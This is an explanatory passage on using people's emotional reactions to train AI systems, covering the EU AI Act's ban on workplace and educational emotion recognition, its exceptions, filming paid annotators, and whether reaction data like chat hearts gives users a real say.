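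Written descriptions are most useful for collecting moral judgments, because someone who reads that a doctor lied to a patient can judge the lie without seeing the patient's face. They are less useful for predicting what people would do themselves, since people resolve some dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, and least useful for learning how an experience feels to the person having it. A developer who wants moral evaluations will therefore seldom need to distress anyone, but one who wants to know how frightening a medical procedure is may have to ask patients who have been through it.

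### European law on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days later, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

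The Act gives two main reasons for the ban. Emotion recognition is unreliable, partly because expressions vary between cultures and situations. Workers and students also have little power to refuse it. Consent is not among the exceptions.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices, posture, typing rhythm and brain signals. The ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from the wording of a text. Detecting a smile is also allowed, but inferring that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. A developer probably couldn't avoid the ban by training a system to convert facial movements directly into a reward without naming an emotion. The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, and a reward based on how pleased a worker looks is very close to a measure of satisfaction.

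The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of approved medical devices, or help for people with conditions such as autism, but not monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. This ban prohibits a call centre from tracking anger in its employees but does not apply to tracking it in customers.

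The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties, which now start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment left the existing bans in place. The Act's transparency duties, which require organisations to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

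In December 2026, the rules would apply to a hospital as follows:

| What the hospital does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers nurses' emotions from their faces to score doctors' conduct | Banned |
| Infers patients' emotions from their faces for the same purpose | Outside the ban. The hospital must tell patients, and the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Infers emotions from the wording of patients' complaints | Outside the ban, because the wording is not biometric data |
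| Asks nurses to report their feelings on a form | Outside the ban, because the nurses state their feelings themselves |

Data protection law still applies to all four. A camera aimed at patients will also record nurses, and the Commission tolerates this only if the hospital takes precautions and the nurses suffer no disadvantage.

### Filming paid annotators

A company might pay annotators to watch videos of people's conduct, record the annotators' faces with a webcam, and train a model on the recordings. The guidelines on emotion recognition do not discuss this case, but their definitions suggest how to treat it.

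Paid annotators probably count as being in a workplace, because the Commission counts virtual spaces as workplaces and includes contractors, trainees and volunteers. Filming them is not enough on its own for a breach, because filming does not infer emotions. But if the company runs emotion recognition software on the footage to produce labels, it is inferring workers' emotions from biometric data for a purpose that is neither medical nor safety-related.

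The company's best defence is that the Act does not cover research and development on a system before its release, or systems built solely for scientific research. That probably protects a university study like Robotaxi, which trained a new model on volunteers' faces. It is less likely to protect a company that uses a commercial emotion recogniser to label its annotators' faces, because that product is already on the market and the company is using it on workers. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. If the company also used the software to withhold pay from annotators who looked inattentive, it would be doing what the ban is meant to prevent.

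Asking annotators to tick "anger" on a form avoids these problems. It also leaves them in control, since they can decline to answer or hide a feeling, which is much harder when their face or brain signals are being recorded. From December 2026, EU rules on platform work also bar digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. It is unclear how far this restricts paid tasks that ask about feelings.

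### Reactions as a way of having a say

A ban on all reaction data would protect people's privacy, but it would also leave them with less influence over AI systems they use every day, because developers who ignore the public's reactions decide alone how those systems behave. Han and colleagues make a similar argument for learning from users. They say the usual methods optimise for "proxy preferences defined by researchers", while users have different goals and values from expert annotators.

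This is a good argument for asking people what they think, but a weaker one for observing their reactions. People have a say only if they know that someone is asking them and what their answer will affect. A user who taps a heart to end a pleasant chat has not agreed to make the chatbot more cheerful and less helpful. Meta also chose which reaction to count and how much weight to give it, so the developers kept most of the power that, on this argument, they should share. Talat and colleagues' criticism of Delphi as "populism without democracy" applies here too.

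The argument therefore best supports asking people openly for their verdicts and feelings, provided they know the purpose, can refuse without penalty, and receive fair pay if it is a job. It also supports using hearts and thumbs if the button says that a tap will help train the system and users can opt out. It gives little support to collecting emoji under general terms of service, and none to secretly reading faces or altering people's feeds to see how they feel.

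If Meta had required users' consent and only one in ten had opted in, it would have needed about ten times as many conversations to collect its 100,000 examples with hearts. It could probably have managed that, since it had more than a million prompts to spare for each version of an experiment. The harder problem is that people who opt in may differ from those who refuse, so the developer still has to ask the others in some way they would accept, such as a short paid survey.
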